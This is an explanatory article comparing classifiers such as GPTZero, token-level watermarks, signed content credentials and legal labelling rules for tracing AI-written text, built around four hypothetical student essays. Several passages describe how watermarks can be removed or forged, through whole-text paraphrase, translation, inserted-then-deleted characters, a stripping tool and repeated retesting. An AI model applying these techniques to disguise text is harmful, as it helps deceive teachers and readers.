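# GPTZero, watermarks and provenance standards: three ways to identify AI-written text

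## Three ways to trace AI text and what each can show

Tracing AI text means determining whether a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, produced all or part of a text. Teachers, editors and publishers began asking for ways to do this soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and since August 2026 European law has required AI companies to make their models' text detectable by machine. There are three broad approaches. Software can examine the finished text for features typical of AI writing, as GPTZero does. The company that runs the model can leave a hidden statistical pattern in the words as the model writes. Or someone can attach a record or notice of origin to the text. These approaches use different evidence and depend on different people, so two of them can disagree about the same essay even when both work properly.

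### Definitions, and who has to cooperate

A *classifier* is a program that has learned from examples to judge, from the text alone, whether a person or an AI wrote it. To build the one described in OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), engineers collected texts that they believed people had written, had various language models respond to the same prompts, and trained another language model on the resulting pairs. They then chose how confident the program had to be before it called a text AI-written. The commercial classifier described in *GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026) has the same basic task. Such software can use stylistic "tells", such as the construction "this isn't X, it's Y" and an overuse of the word "quietly", which are both listed in *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. A classifier's great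 advantage is that it needs no cooperation from the AI company or the writer. However, it infers origin from style, and people can also write in the style it associates with AI.

A *watermark* is a statistical pattern in a model's word choices, invisible to readers but detectable with a *key*, the secret number that determines the pattern. A language model writes one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and often several tokens would work equally well. In Anthropic's example, either "overcast" or "grey" could follow "The weather today was cold and". Normally the model uses a random number to choose between them. With the watermark on, the key and the few preceding words determine the choice, and anyone who has the key can later check how well a text fits the choices it would have produced. The AI company has to build in the pattern and then either run the test or let others run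 it. Srinivasan (2024) points out in *Detecting AI fingerprints*, a guide for policymakers, that each developer can build a detector only for its own watermark. A teacher who doesn't know where an essay came from would have to try every company's detector, and could still miss the right one.

A *content credential* is a cryptographically signed record of a file's origin and edits, in a format set by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a cross-industry group. The record is part of the file's metadata, which is stored with the content, and the signature lets a reader's software check who issued the record and whether anyone has altered it since. People can remove the record but cannot easily forge one, according to OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). The method therefore depends on the provider signing the file and on every program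 and platform that later handles it preserving the record. Credentials are hard to use with plain text, because copying a paragraph out of a file leaves the metadata behind. Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes using credentials for supported file types, such as PNG and JPEG images, and a watermark for the text itself.

A *label* is a notice readers can see that says a text came from AI. The publisher adds it, so it depends entirely on the publisher's honesty. European law distinguishes *labelling* from *marking*, the machine-readable sign that the model's provider must add. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg warns companies that a provider's mark does not fulfil their own duty to disclose.

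### Four questions and four essays

Someone who asks "is this AI?" may want to know whether an AI was involved at all, which AI it was, how much of the text it wrote, or who the author is. Evidence that helps answer one of these questions can be nearly useless for another. Four invented essays illustrate this.

- **Essay (a):** Claude wrote all of it.
- **Essay (b):** A student wrote it, and Claude proofread it.
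- **Essay (c):** A model that anyone can download and run at home wrote it, and left no watermark.
- **Essay (d):** Claude wrote it, and a student then rewrote it heavily.

All four involved an AI, so a perfect detector of AI involvement would flag them all, including (b), which many teachers would readily accept.

A watermark gives strong evidence of which AI wrote a text when it is present, but very little when it is absent. With its key, Anthropic can estimate only the likelihood that a text was "partly written by Claude". A long, unedited essay (a) should test positive. Essay (c) will test negative, as would an essay by a student who has never used a chatbot, so a negative result doesn't show that a human wrote the text. The maker of the downloadable model can't help either, since Srinivasan notes that a developer can no longer see what such a model generates once people run it on their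 own machines. A classifier is the only one of these tools with much chance of identifying (c) as AI-written.

It is harder to tell how much of a text the AI wrote. Anthropic says its watermark cannot separate "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this". According to its help page, proofread text can carry a mark, but according to its August post, a light proofread may leave too few corrections for the mark to be detected. Both can be true because the watermark attaches only to words that Claude chooses. The result for essay (b) would then depend on the essay's length and how much Claude corrected, so a student with weaker grammar would be more likely to test positive than one who makes few errors.

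Whether essay (d) counts as AI text depends on the definition. *HART*, a collection of test texts that Bao and colleagues published in 2025, includes close counterparts to three of the essays. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) describes HART as containing unedited human texts, human drafts refined by an AI, AI drafts that a person or a program made to sound more human, and direct AI output. One of HART's tasks groups the refined human drafts with the human texts and the humanized AI drafts with the AI output. Under that rule, the label depends on who wrote the first draft, so (d) is AI text. Anthropic says it is arguable whether text is still AI-generated after a writer has replaced every word. A heavy rewrite falls somewhere between that case and direct AI output, so whether a detector that passes (d) has made an error depends on the rule chosen.

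Real collaboration is messier than any of the four essays. For *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) gave people a text editor with a built-in language model and logged every edit and prompt. They kept 362 texts by 99 writers, about a quarter of them written without AI. The texts averaged 459 words, with about half of the tokens coming from the AI and about 23 switches between human and AI passages. Calling such a text "AI-generated" requires a threshold, and the researchers criticize earlier studies for often leaving theirs unstated.

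They then used the same texts but changed what the detectors had to identify. GPTZero had an F1 score of 0.908 at finding documents in which AI had written at least half the tokens. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when a detector misses AI text and when it flags human text.) Next the researchers applied a rule closer to many universities' policies, under which AI sentences were acceptable only if the writer had asked for nothing more than language polishing. GPTZero's score dropped to 0.255, and the score of Pangram, a rival commercial classifier, fell from 0.932 to 0.250. Neither product was built for the second task, and it is hard to see how any program could do it well from the words alone, since the difference lies in a prompt that the reader never sees.

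*Watermarks are not the solution* (Earp, 2026) summarizes an argument Earp made with three colleagues that even flawless detection might be a poor guide to a person's intellectual contribution. The student behind essay (d) might have given Claude a thesis and all the evidence, or only a title. Another student might take an entire argument from a chatbot and then type every sentence unaided. No method described here would reliably catch that, though it is arguably the more serious borrowing. Anthropic says its watermark has no bearing on ownership or authorship.

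### Why the share of AI essays matters

Two numbers describe how well a detector performs. *Recall* is the share of AI-written texts that it correctly flags. The *false-positive rate* is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags. A teacher looking at a flagged essay needs to know the chance that the flag is right, which depends on both rates and on how many of the essays are AI-written.

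The share of a detector's flags that are correct depends on how many of the essays are AI-written, even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose a school runs 1,000 essays, each wholly human or wholly AI, through a detector with 97% recall and a 1% false-positive rate (invented figures). If 100 essays are AI-written, the detector flags 97 of them and wrongly flags 9 of the 900 human essays, so about 92% of its flags are correct. If only 20 are AI-written, it flags about 19 of them and wrongly flags about 10 of the 980 human essays, so only about 66% of its flags are correct.

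| AI-written essays in 1,000 | AI essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97 | 9 | 92% |
| 20 | 19.4 | 9.8 | 66% |
| 10 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 49% |

If *p* is the share of AI-written essays, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When AI essays are rare, *f* affects this share more than *r* does. In the 20-essay case, raising recall from 97% to 100% increases the share by less than one percentage point, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% increases it to about 95%.

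A student's risk of being falsely flagged grows with each essay. A student who never uses AI and submits 20 essays to this detector has about an 18% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. The errors may well not be independent. If they depend on stable features of a person's style, most students will never be falsely flagged and a few will be flagged repeatedly. Srinivasan judged that even a 1% false-positive rate was unlikely to be good enough for many uses, including education.

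Watermarks can also turn up by chance in human writing, so the same arithmetic applies to them. OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that its own text watermark had a low false-positive rate but would still produce many false positives over a large volume of text. It saw signed metadata as better in this respect because, it said, signed metadata has no false positives. That claim is about the signature, and a valid credential on a file that an AI had proofread would not show how much of the text the AI had written.

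### The first attempts, 2022 to 2024

Edward Tian built GPTZero over the winter break of his final year at Princeton, in the weeks after ChatGPT caught on, and put it on a free hosting page. *'We don't want to be a policeman of the Internet'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 30,000 people arrived within a week and the site crashed. Competitors followed quickly. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text in Computing Education* (2023) searched for public detectors in January and February 2023 and chose eight to study, after discarding some that looked like copies of an older open-source tool. Tian has since described detection as an "initial response" and a sort of "band-aid" for larger questions about writing. The writing-software firm Superhuman agreed to buy his company in June 2026.

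OpenAI released its own classifier on January 31, 2023. On a test set of English texts, it caught 26% of the AI-written ones and wrongly flagged 9% of the human ones. At those rates, in the school with 100 AI-written essays in 1,000, the classifier would flag 26 AI essays and 81 human ones, so about three flags in four would be wrong. OpenAI called its test a "challenge set", so the classifier might have done better on ordinary essays. The company told users not to base decisions mainly on the tool, called it very unreliable below 1,000 characters, and warned that people could edit AI text to evade it. It withdrew the classifier on July 20, 2023, citing its low accuracy.

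By then OpenAI was also working on a watermark, based on an idea proposed in 2022 by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who co-wrote the classifier announcement. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had a tool for catching students who cheat with ChatGPT but had not released it. Willison (2024), summarizing the story, wrote that working prototypes had existed for a couple of years. The newspaper also saw internal documents about a survey OpenAI commissioned in April 2023, in which people worldwide favored an AI detection tool by four to one.

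OpenAI confirmed that August that it had a text watermark and explained its hesitation. It said the method was highly accurate and held up against local changes such as paraphrasing, but did much worse when someone ran the whole text through a translation system or had another model reword it. A user could also ask ChatGPT to insert a special character between every two words, then delete the characters. OpenAI considered such tricks trivial for bad actors. It also worried that a watermark might stigmatize legitimate use of AI as a writing aid by people whose first language is not English, who could easily include the student who submitted essay (b).

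OpenAI did not announce watermarking for ChatGPT's text until October 2026, in response to the European rules. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) still described the technology as early, with significant limitations.

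## The case for watermarking text as it is generated

An AI company that watermarks its text knows exactly which pattern to look for. That pattern does not depend on how any person writes, so the company can calculate how often human text would match it by chance. A student who writes unusually formal prose or uses a second language should have the same small risk as everyone else of being wrongly flagged. The watermark also survives copying and pasting, because it consists of the words themselves.

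### Counting green tokens

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a scheme simple enough to work through by hand. Each time the model is about to write a token, the software takes four steps:

1. It combines the preceding token or tokens with a key to start a random number generator, so the same tokens and key always produce the same numbers.
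2. It uses those numbers to split the vocabulary, typically 50,000 tokens or more, into a green list and a red list.
3. It adds a small bonus to the model's score for every green token.
4. It turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token as usual.

The bonus has an effect only where several words would do about equally well. There, it makes the model more likely to choose a green one. After "Barack", the score for "Obama" is so high that the model will write it whichever list it is on. The lists change with every token, so a word that is green in one sentence may be red in the next.

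To test a text, someone with the key rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens, which requires neither the model nor the original prompt. If *G* is the number of green tokens, *T* the total number of tokens and *g* the share that would be green by chance, the test statistic is

*z* = (*G* − *gT*) / √(*Tg*(1 − *g*)).

This is how many standard deviations the green count is above the count expected by chance. The table uses *g* = 0.5 and assumes that 70% of a watermarked text's tokens are green.

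| Text | Green tokens | *z* | Chance of a human text scoring as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 140 | 5.7 | about 1 in 100 million |
| 20 tokens | 14 | 1.8 | about 1 in 17 |
| 200 tokens, half of them replaced by human words | 120 | 2.8 | about 1 in 350 |

The first two texts have the same share of green tokens, but a single sentence offers too little evidence. At a constant green share, *z* doubles when the text becomes four times as long. In the half-replaced text, 70 of the 100 remaining AI tokens are green, along with about 50 of the 100 human ones. (This assumes that the human words form one block.)

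Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed calling a text watermarked when *z* exceeds 4, which would wrongly flag about 3 human texts in 100,000. A student who submits 20 essays and never uses AI would have about a 0.06% chance of being flagged at least once, compared with 18% under the hypothetical detector in the previous section. To test how many AI texts this threshold would miss, the researchers had OPT-1.3B, a small open model, write about 500 passages of 200 tokens each from news-style prompts. An average of 159.5 tokens per passage were green, and the test caught 98.4% of the passages. In most of the passages it missed, the model had little freedom in its wording, typically because it was reciting text it had memorized.

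The false-positive calculation assumes that each token in human text is green or not independently of the others, like coin flips, but repetition breaks that assumption. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human-written biography gains another green token each time it repeats the name. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated phrase only once.

### Changing only the source of randomness

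The green bonus slightly changes the model's probabilities, but Scott Aaronson's scheme, devised at OpenAI in the fall of 2022, leaves them unchanged. In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, Aaronson describes it as replacing some of the randomness in the model's draws with numbers that look random but depend on a key.

In the basic version, the software uses the key and the preceding tokens to compute a number *rᵢ* between 0 and 1 for each candidate token *i*. It then picks the token with the largest *rᵢ*^(1/*pᵢ*), where *pᵢ* is the probability the model assigns to token *i*. Averaged over possible keys, this rule selects each token with exactly the probability the model assigned. The selected tokens tend to have high numbers, which leaves a trace in the text. The numbers average 1/2 in human text, but when the software chooses between two equally likely tokens, it picks the one with the higher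 number, which averages 2/3.

Google DeepMind published SynthID-Text in *Nature* in 2024, and Anthropic adapted it for Claude. It gets a similar result with a tournament. In one round, the software draws two candidate tokens according to the model's probabilities. The key and the preceding tokens determine each candidate's score, which is 0 or 1. The candidate with the higher score wins, and ties are broken at random. If the candidates are different tokens, four pairs of scores are equally likely (0 and 0, 0 and 1, 1 and 0, 1 and 1). The winner scores 1 in three of the four, so its average score is 0.75. If both candidates are the same token, their shared score averages 0.5, as in human text.

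This is why factual passages carry so little signal. Suppose "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely. Two draws will differ half the time, so the winner's score averages 0.625. If the model is 99% sure of the next word, two draws differ only about 2% of the time, and the average is 0.505. With one round per token, a text made up entirely of even choices would reach *z* = 4 after about 256 tokens. A text in which the model was always 99% sure would need about 160,000. The full tournament has several rounds and extracts more evidence from each token, but it still needs some uncertainty. Anthropic gives the example of Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, a title with only one right continuation after the first word.

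How well code can be watermarked is less clear. Anthropic says that code generally carries less of the watermark than other writing, and that the mark can appear in places such as comments, where the wording is arbitrary. Aaronson thinks most code leaves plenty of room for a watermark, since programmers can name variables freely and write a+b or b+a.

### The complaint that watermarks spoil prose

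*AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, a guide by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, calls the loss of precision the foundational criticism of text watermarks. In theory, a model should choose the word that best fits a passage's meaning and tone, so any other influence on the choice seems to make the writing worse. The technology blogger John Gruber called Claude's watermark a perversion of writing. In a follow-up, quoted by a commenter on Aaronson's post, Gruber conceded that the watermark might not reduce quality but thought this "highly unlikely".

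Even without a watermark, a model does not produce one best text. Raschka, who writes books on building language models, points out that most models do not take the highest-scoring word each time, because they would then keep giving the same response. Raschka's example is a short description of a cold day with seven interchangeable pairs of words, such as a "light" or "gentle" breeze and a "cup" or "mug" of tea. Those pairs allow 128 versions, none clearly better than the others. An ordinary model picks one at random, while a watermarked model picks one using the key, which does not favor worse versions.

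Google tested this on live users by giving part of Gemini's traffic a watermarked model and comparing its thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those for the ordinary model. The test covered nearly twenty million responses, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026), and Anthropic's summary says it found no statistically significant difference. Human raters who compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality either. A test of that size should reveal a general decline, but most users would not give a thumbs-down over one slightly worse adjective, so the side-by-side comparison is more relevant to Gruber's worry. Goedecke's *Readers can't identify watermarked AI text* describes an informal online quiz that showed readers three answers to each question, one of them marked with SynthID-Text. Readers couldn't pick out the marked answer.

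The complaint is stronger against green lists, which make some words more likely than the model would have. Schemes that preserve the probabilities can still make a model's answers vary less from one attempt to the next, because the watermark pushes toward the same choice when the key and the preceding words are the same. OpenAI designed its textGrain watermark partly to reduce such repetition. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) describes it as combining the randomness of green lists with the unbiased choices of Aaronson's scheme. The added variety weakens the signal, which makes the watermark harder to detect.

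Some users also feared surveillance. Anthropic says that neither the watermark nor its key contains anything that could identify a user, an organization or a chat. Aaronson thinks a watermark could include the model's name and perhaps a few more bits of information, so users have to trust the company on this.

### The watermarks now in Claude and ChatGPT

AI companies had a commercial reason to delay watermarking. Aaronson says OpenAI's leaders decided against a watermark mainly because they feared losing customers to a rival that had none. Willison reports that in OpenAI's own survey, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a competitor did not. Google still began watermarking Gemini's consumer products in 2024, though it tightly restricted who could test for the mark. Anthropic and OpenAI followed only when European law required marking.

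Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026 and applies it worldwide, with no way for users to turn it off. Anthropic's current list covers:

- Fable and Mythos from version 5 onward
- Opus 3, and Opus 4.5 through 5.5
- Sonnet 4.5 through 5.5
- Haiku 4.5 and 5.5

Six of the older models may not mark text reliably if a developer changes the default settings for choosing words. The watermark also appears when people use the listed models, except Opus 3, through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services.

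Testing for the mark is much more restricted. Anthropic first promised a public detection service, but the detector is still in private preview. Regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organizations and European civil society groups can ask for access, as can some businesses that need to check their own output. A school might therefore qualify, but a parent or an accused student would not.

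OpenAI took a narrower approach in October. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the company planned to add textGrain over the following weeks to eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, but only in the EU. Developers anywhere can switch it on for selected models. OpenAI gives its detector only to approved researchers and expert organizations, and says it won't put the tool on the public web because it could miss watermarks or produce false positives. The company also plans to release the technology as open source.

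In OpenAI's published tests, which used a target false-positive rate of 1%, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of 400-token ones. Detection was "substantially lower" for mathematics, as expected from the tournament arithmetic. Changing 25% of the words reduced detection to 17%. OpenAI said textGrain did at least as well as the other methods it tried, including SynthID-Text, but gave no figures for the comparison.

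A false-positive rate of 1% is far higher than Kirchenbauer's 3 in 100,000. At 1%, about a third of the flags would be wrong if only 20 of 1,000 essays were AI-written, as in the earlier school example. A company can make false accusations as rare as it likes by requiring stronger evidence, but it will then miss more short and edited texts.

### Editing, paraphrase and forgery

Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated that removing their watermark from a long text would mean changing roughly a quarter of the tokens or more, even for someone who knew the lists. OpenAI's 17% looks much worse partly because the calculation began with a text in which every token was green, and a real watermark is weaker. Editing also does more damage than the number of changed words suggests, because each new word alters the context the detector uses to check the words after it.

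OpenAI's 2024 concern about rewording and translating whole texts still applies. Aaronson calls it the central technical drawback of watermarking. Researchers are trying to watermark the underlying ideas instead of individual tokens, and Aaronson finds the results promising. However, a theoretical result by Barak and colleagues suggests that no watermark can be foolproof.

Classifiers have trouble with altered text too. *Synthetic Text Detection in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) compared six watermarks with two classifiers, using untouched text and text altered to disguise its origin. The classifiers did better on short texts and the watermarks held up better when individual words changed, but no method performed best in every setting.

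People can also forge a watermark, making human writing appear to come from a watermarked model, as *Securing Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of security research, reports. The calculated false-positive rate covers only chance matches, so it doesn't measure how often someone might frame another writer. Such a case is harder to contest when the detector is restricted because, as ArentFox Schiff notes, only the company with the key can run the test, and nobody can confirm the result independently.

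### What a watermark shows for the four essays

Essay (a) should test positive for the watermark, though an essay on psychology is more likely to do so than a page of algebra. A positive result would be strong evidence that Claude was involved, unless the watermark was forged.

Essay (c) will test negative because a person who runs a downloaded model at home controls the step that adds these watermarks. The software adds them when it draws each word, after the model has calculated the probabilities.

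Suppose essay (b) has 800 tokens and is tested with the green-list scheme, and that 70% of the tokens Claude chose are green, as before. If Claude chose only 40 of the tokens, about 408 would be green and *z* would be 0.6, far too low to detect the watermark. If Claude had rewritten half the essay, about 480 would be green and *z* would be 5.7.

Essay (d) could give the same result. If the student replaced half of Claude's 800 tokens in one block, about 480 of the 800 would again be green. If the student's changes were spread through every sentence instead, the test would probably miss the watermark, judging by OpenAI's 17% figure. So a *z* of 5.7 could come from a student who wrote an essay and had Claude redo half of it, or from one who had Claude write the essay and redid half.

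## The case for signed records and labels required by law

A signed record could tell those two students apart if their software had recorded each step. One file would show that an AI edited a human draft, and the other that a person edited an AI draft. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), content credentials can record when someone created, edited, translated or published a file, and whether AI generated the content or made significant or minor edits. Checking a credential means comparing numbers that either match or don't, so it involves no statistical guess.

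### How a content credential works

C2PA's technical specification describes a process with four main steps:

1. The program that creates or edits a file writes a list of statements about it, called assertions, such as which tool made the file and what the tool did.
2. The program computes a *hash* of the content, a short string that serves as a fingerprint. The same content always gives the same hash, and any change gives a different one.
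3. The program ties the statements and the hash together and signs them with a private key.
4. The reader's software recomputes the hash, checks the signature, and looks for the signer's certificate on a list of trusted issuers.

A program that later edits the file can add its own signed record to the earlier ones. If the record and the content are intact, the reader's software reports the credential as "valid". If the signer is also on C2PA's list, the software reports it as "trusted". A result of "none found" can mean the file never had a credential or that it lost one.

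According to C2PA's explainer for general readers, credentials marked "valid" or "trusted" may still contain false statements. Even a correct record can have limits. A word processor could correctly record that a student typed 600 words, even if the student was copying them from a chatbot on another screen. The history can also have gaps. If someone changes a file in a program that doesn't support credentials and then opens it in one that does, the signer of the second program's record implicitly vouches for the unrecorded changes.

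Signatures have also failed in practice. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Adam Horshack got a Nikon camera to sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's checking tool still reported the signature as valid, another tool reported it as invalid, and neither showed the revocation. The researchers could also replace a credential's timestamp without detection. One image from an Arizona government pilot passed verification in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file.

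OpenAI's 2024 statement that signed metadata has no false positives was therefore too strong. The researchers found no fault in the cryptography, and most of their proposed fixes are straightforward, such as requiring software to check for revoked certificates. But they said version 2.4 of the specification, released in April 2026, addressed none of their concerns. For now, they advised against relying on credentials for high-stakes uses such as legal evidence. A hearing that could end in a student's expulsion seems to call for similar caution.

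### Why plain text is the hard case

Credentials work with PDFs and common Office files, so a student could hand in a word-processor document with its history attached. If the student copied the text into an email, the email would not include that history.

C2PA added a method for unformatted text in version 2.3 of its specification, in December 2025, and kept it in version 2.4. The method uses *variation selectors*, invisible characters that normally select which form of the preceding character is displayed. There are 256 of them, one for each possible value of a byte, so software can use them to encode an entire signed record. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* places them at the end of the text, where they survive copying and pasting. A 5,000-byte record would need 5,000 of them, more than the number of visible characters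 in a typical 600-word essay.

Suppose Anthropic signed essay (a) this way. If the student changed "grey" to "gray", the record would remain but the hash would no longer match. The checker would report that the text had changed, but not whether the student had altered one letter or half the essay. Retyping the essay, or copying everything except the end, would remove the record. Some harmless differences don't affect the match. Computers can store "é" in two ways, so *c2pa_unstructured_text*, another software library for this method, standardizes accented letters before computing the hash, according to its documentation. According to the same documentation, the specification reserves the method for cases where nothing else is feasible. Web pages and source code have their own methods.

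Some of the people who maintain Unicode, the standard for representing text on computers, have criticized the scheme. In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, Constable and Hadley (2026) told Unicode's technical committee that the scheme violates the standard's rules for variation selectors. The committee had already agreed that invisible characters are generally a poor way to carry such information because they can interfere with searching and displaying text. Constable and Hadley conceded that C2PA's design was unlikely to cause those problems.

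Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lists chat text among the outputs it signs. Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* offers a free tool that reads the credentials on Claude's image files without uploading them, but it does not check text. OpenAI began adding credentials to images in 2024. Its images now also carry a SynthID watermark, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), so that some evidence remains if a screenshot or file conversion removes the metadata. Supported audio has carried a SynthID watermark since July 2026, but OpenAI's help page lists no credential for it. For text, both companies rely on the watermarks described in the previous section.

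### Saving a copy of what the model wrote

An AI company could also keep a searchable record of its models' output, which would require no hidden pattern or change to the wording. In 2023, the Harvard Library Innovation Lab proposed that companies send a fingerprint and creation date for each output to a shared database, which it called a "hashes common". Anyone could check a text against several companies' records at once. An ordinary hash would no longer match after a single edit, so the database would need fingerprints that still match slightly altered text. The Lab acknowledged that the reliability of such matching would limit the database.

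The Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening Information Integrity with Provenance for AI-Generated Text Using ‘Fuzzy Provenance’ Solutions* proposes letting readers highlight a passage and use ordinary web search to find exact matches online. It calls this provenance "fuzzy" because a match may not exist, or may not settle where the text came from. Optionally, AI companies would also let search engines index the output of their free models, so that a match could lead to a page marked "ChatGPT Record". These records would not include text that a student generated with a paid subscription.

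The privacy risk is considerable. The proposal would publish only the model's side of each conversation, with personal information removed, but it acknowledges that someone might still identify the user from the answers taken together. The proposed safeguards include removing precise locations and shuffling the order of the answers. The method could also require users to opt in, though according to the proposal this might greatly reduce its reliability.

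Leaving out the prompts creates another problem. If the student behind essay (b) pasted in a whole draft and asked Claude for a corrected version, Claude's output would contain nearly every sentence the student wrote. A search would then match essay (b) almost as well as essay (a). The prompt would clear the student, but publishing prompts would expose far more about everyone else. A private log that a company searches only at the user's request would avoid much of that exposure, but it would require the user's cooperation.

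### What European law requires

Article 50 of the EU AI Act divides responsibility between the companies that provide AI systems and the organizations that publish the systems' output.

Providers must ensure that synthetic text, images, audio and video carry a machine-readable mark and are detectable as AI output. Article 50(2) exempts systems to the extent that they only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input, and a separate exception covers some law enforcement uses. Proofreading essay (b) could well fall under the editing exception. Edwards (2026) argues in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* that the exception makes a mark unnecessary in such cases but does not forbid one, so Anthropic can mark the corrections anyway.

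Publishers must label AI-generated or manipulated text only if they publish it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. According to Barnes & Thornburg, such matters include politics, public health, consumer safety, and economic or scientific developments open to public debate. No label is required if a person has genuinely reviewed the text and a person or organization takes legal responsibility for publishing it. A grammar check does not count as review. A newspaper can therefore publish an article written entirely by AI without a label if an editor has properly reviewed it, so a missing label is weak evidence that a person wrote the text.

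The labelling duty has applied since August 2, 2026. AI systems released after that date had to mark their output immediately, while those already on the market had until December 2.

In June 2026 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how companies can comply. Companies that follow it benefit from a presumption of compliance, while others have to show that their own methods are adequate. The law firm Wilson Sonsini summarizes its main requirements for providers:

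- **Marks:** Images, audio, video and PDFs need signed metadata and a watermark. Free-form text needs only a watermark, and text under 200 tokens needs none.
- **Detectors:** Providers must offer users, authorities and others a way to check for their marks, generally free of charge and without keeping the submitted content.
- **Logging:** Companies may add fingerprinting or logging, but don't have to.
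- **Compatibility:** By February 2, 2027, providers must make their watermark detectors work together or give people a way to find the right one.

The Code treats free-form text as unable to carry metadata, even though C2PA had published a method for it six months earlier. This seems reasonable because that method breaks easily. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, notes that the Code does not name C2PA for other files, but that no other technology meets the Code's criteria for signed metadata. Signatories agree to preserve existing metadata marks where feasible and to prohibit users from deliberately removing metadata.

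Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to their text detectors, which is hard to reconcile with the Code's detector requirement, at least as Wilson Sonsini describes it. Restricting access does help security, because someone with unlimited access could keep editing and retesting a text until the watermark disappeared. The Code encourages protections such as request limits, which would partly address this problem while still letting an accused student run a test.

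Compatibility matters for accuracy as well as convenience. If a teacher runs a human-written essay through five companies' detectors, each with a 1% false-positive rate, the essay has about a 5% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once (assuming independent errors). A public marker identifying the right detector would avoid most of those extra tests.

According to Barnes & Thornburg, roughly 190 companies have committed to the framework. Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft among them.

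### China and California

China's *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in force since September 2025, explicitly cover text. They go further than the European rules by requiring AI services to add visible labels in many cases, as well as hidden ones in file metadata. Users who publish AI content must declare it, and platforms must check uploaded files for the hidden labels. A service may provide content without a visible label if the user requests this and accepts responsibility for labelling, but the service must then keep a log for at least six months.

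California's AI Transparency Act took effect in August 2026 and applies to generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. The statute names only image, video and audio content in its marking and detection duties, and Barnes & Thornburg also says it excludes text, although Edwards says it covers AI-generated text. The Act therefore does not require the watermarks in Claude and ChatGPT.

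### Can a rule work if deceivers can avoid it?

Supporters think people should be able to find out where the content they see came from. OpenAI's *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) adds that marks can help expose disinformation campaigns and protect elections. The argument for making marks compulsory is also commercial, because a rule that binds every major provider removes much of the fear of losing customers that held back OpenAI's first watermark.

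The main objection is that people who want to deceive will use a model that leaves no mark, or remove the mark afterwards. Soon after Anthropic's announcement, the developer Guillaume Meyer released a tool that Meyer says can strip the watermark from Claude's text. Edwards compares mandatory marking to the "hopeless history" of laws requiring labels on spam, and expects unscrupulous people to evade it. But Edwards thinks the watermark will probably still work in ordinary use, because most people won't look for removal tools. Article 50 requires marks to be robust only as far as technically feasible, so the existence of a removal tool does not in itself put Anthropic in breach.

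The rule helps more if more people use marked services. Suppose 100 of 1,000 essays are AI-written, and that detectors catch 80% of marked essays and wrongly flag 1% of the others. About 6% of the essays that passed would still be AI-written if half the AI essays came from marked services, compared with about 3% if 90% did. That improvement would be useful to a school, but it would matter much less against a disinformation campaign, whose operators have a strong reason to choose an unmarked model. The supporters' argument about elections is therefore weaker than their argument about everyday use.

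Edwards also worries that platforms might start treating a mark as a sign that content is false or unlawful. A UK parliamentary briefing earlier in 2026 found no major platform that filters content by watermark.

### The four essays

| Essay | Content credential | Search of saved outputs | Provider's duty under EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Claude wrote it | None if copied from a chat | Would match | Anthropic must mark it |
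| (b) Claude proofread it | Could show a human draft with AI edits | Might match almost entirely | The editing exception may apply |
| (c) A downloaded model wrote it | None | No company has a copy | The user can run the model without a mark |
| (d) A student rewrote Claude's draft | Could show an AI draft with human edits | Would match only surviving passages | Anthropic must mark the draft, but the rewrite may erase the mark |

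The histories for (b) and (d) would exist only if every program the student used recorded its part, and few programs can do so yet. By May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed C2PA's conformance program, although other products also use the standard. European law won't require students to disclose their use of AI in an essay handed in to a teacher, because the essay is not published to inform the public. A school that wants disclosure has to require it itself.

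## GPTZero's case for an independent detector

A person who runs a downloaded model at home can choose not to watermark, sign or log its text, so none of the methods described so far would identify essay (c). GPTZero needs only the text. The company argues that people will therefore always need an outside detector, whatever the AI companies build. That argument depends on the classifier's accuracy, especially on how rarely it flags people who wrote their own work.

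### How GPTZero classifies a text

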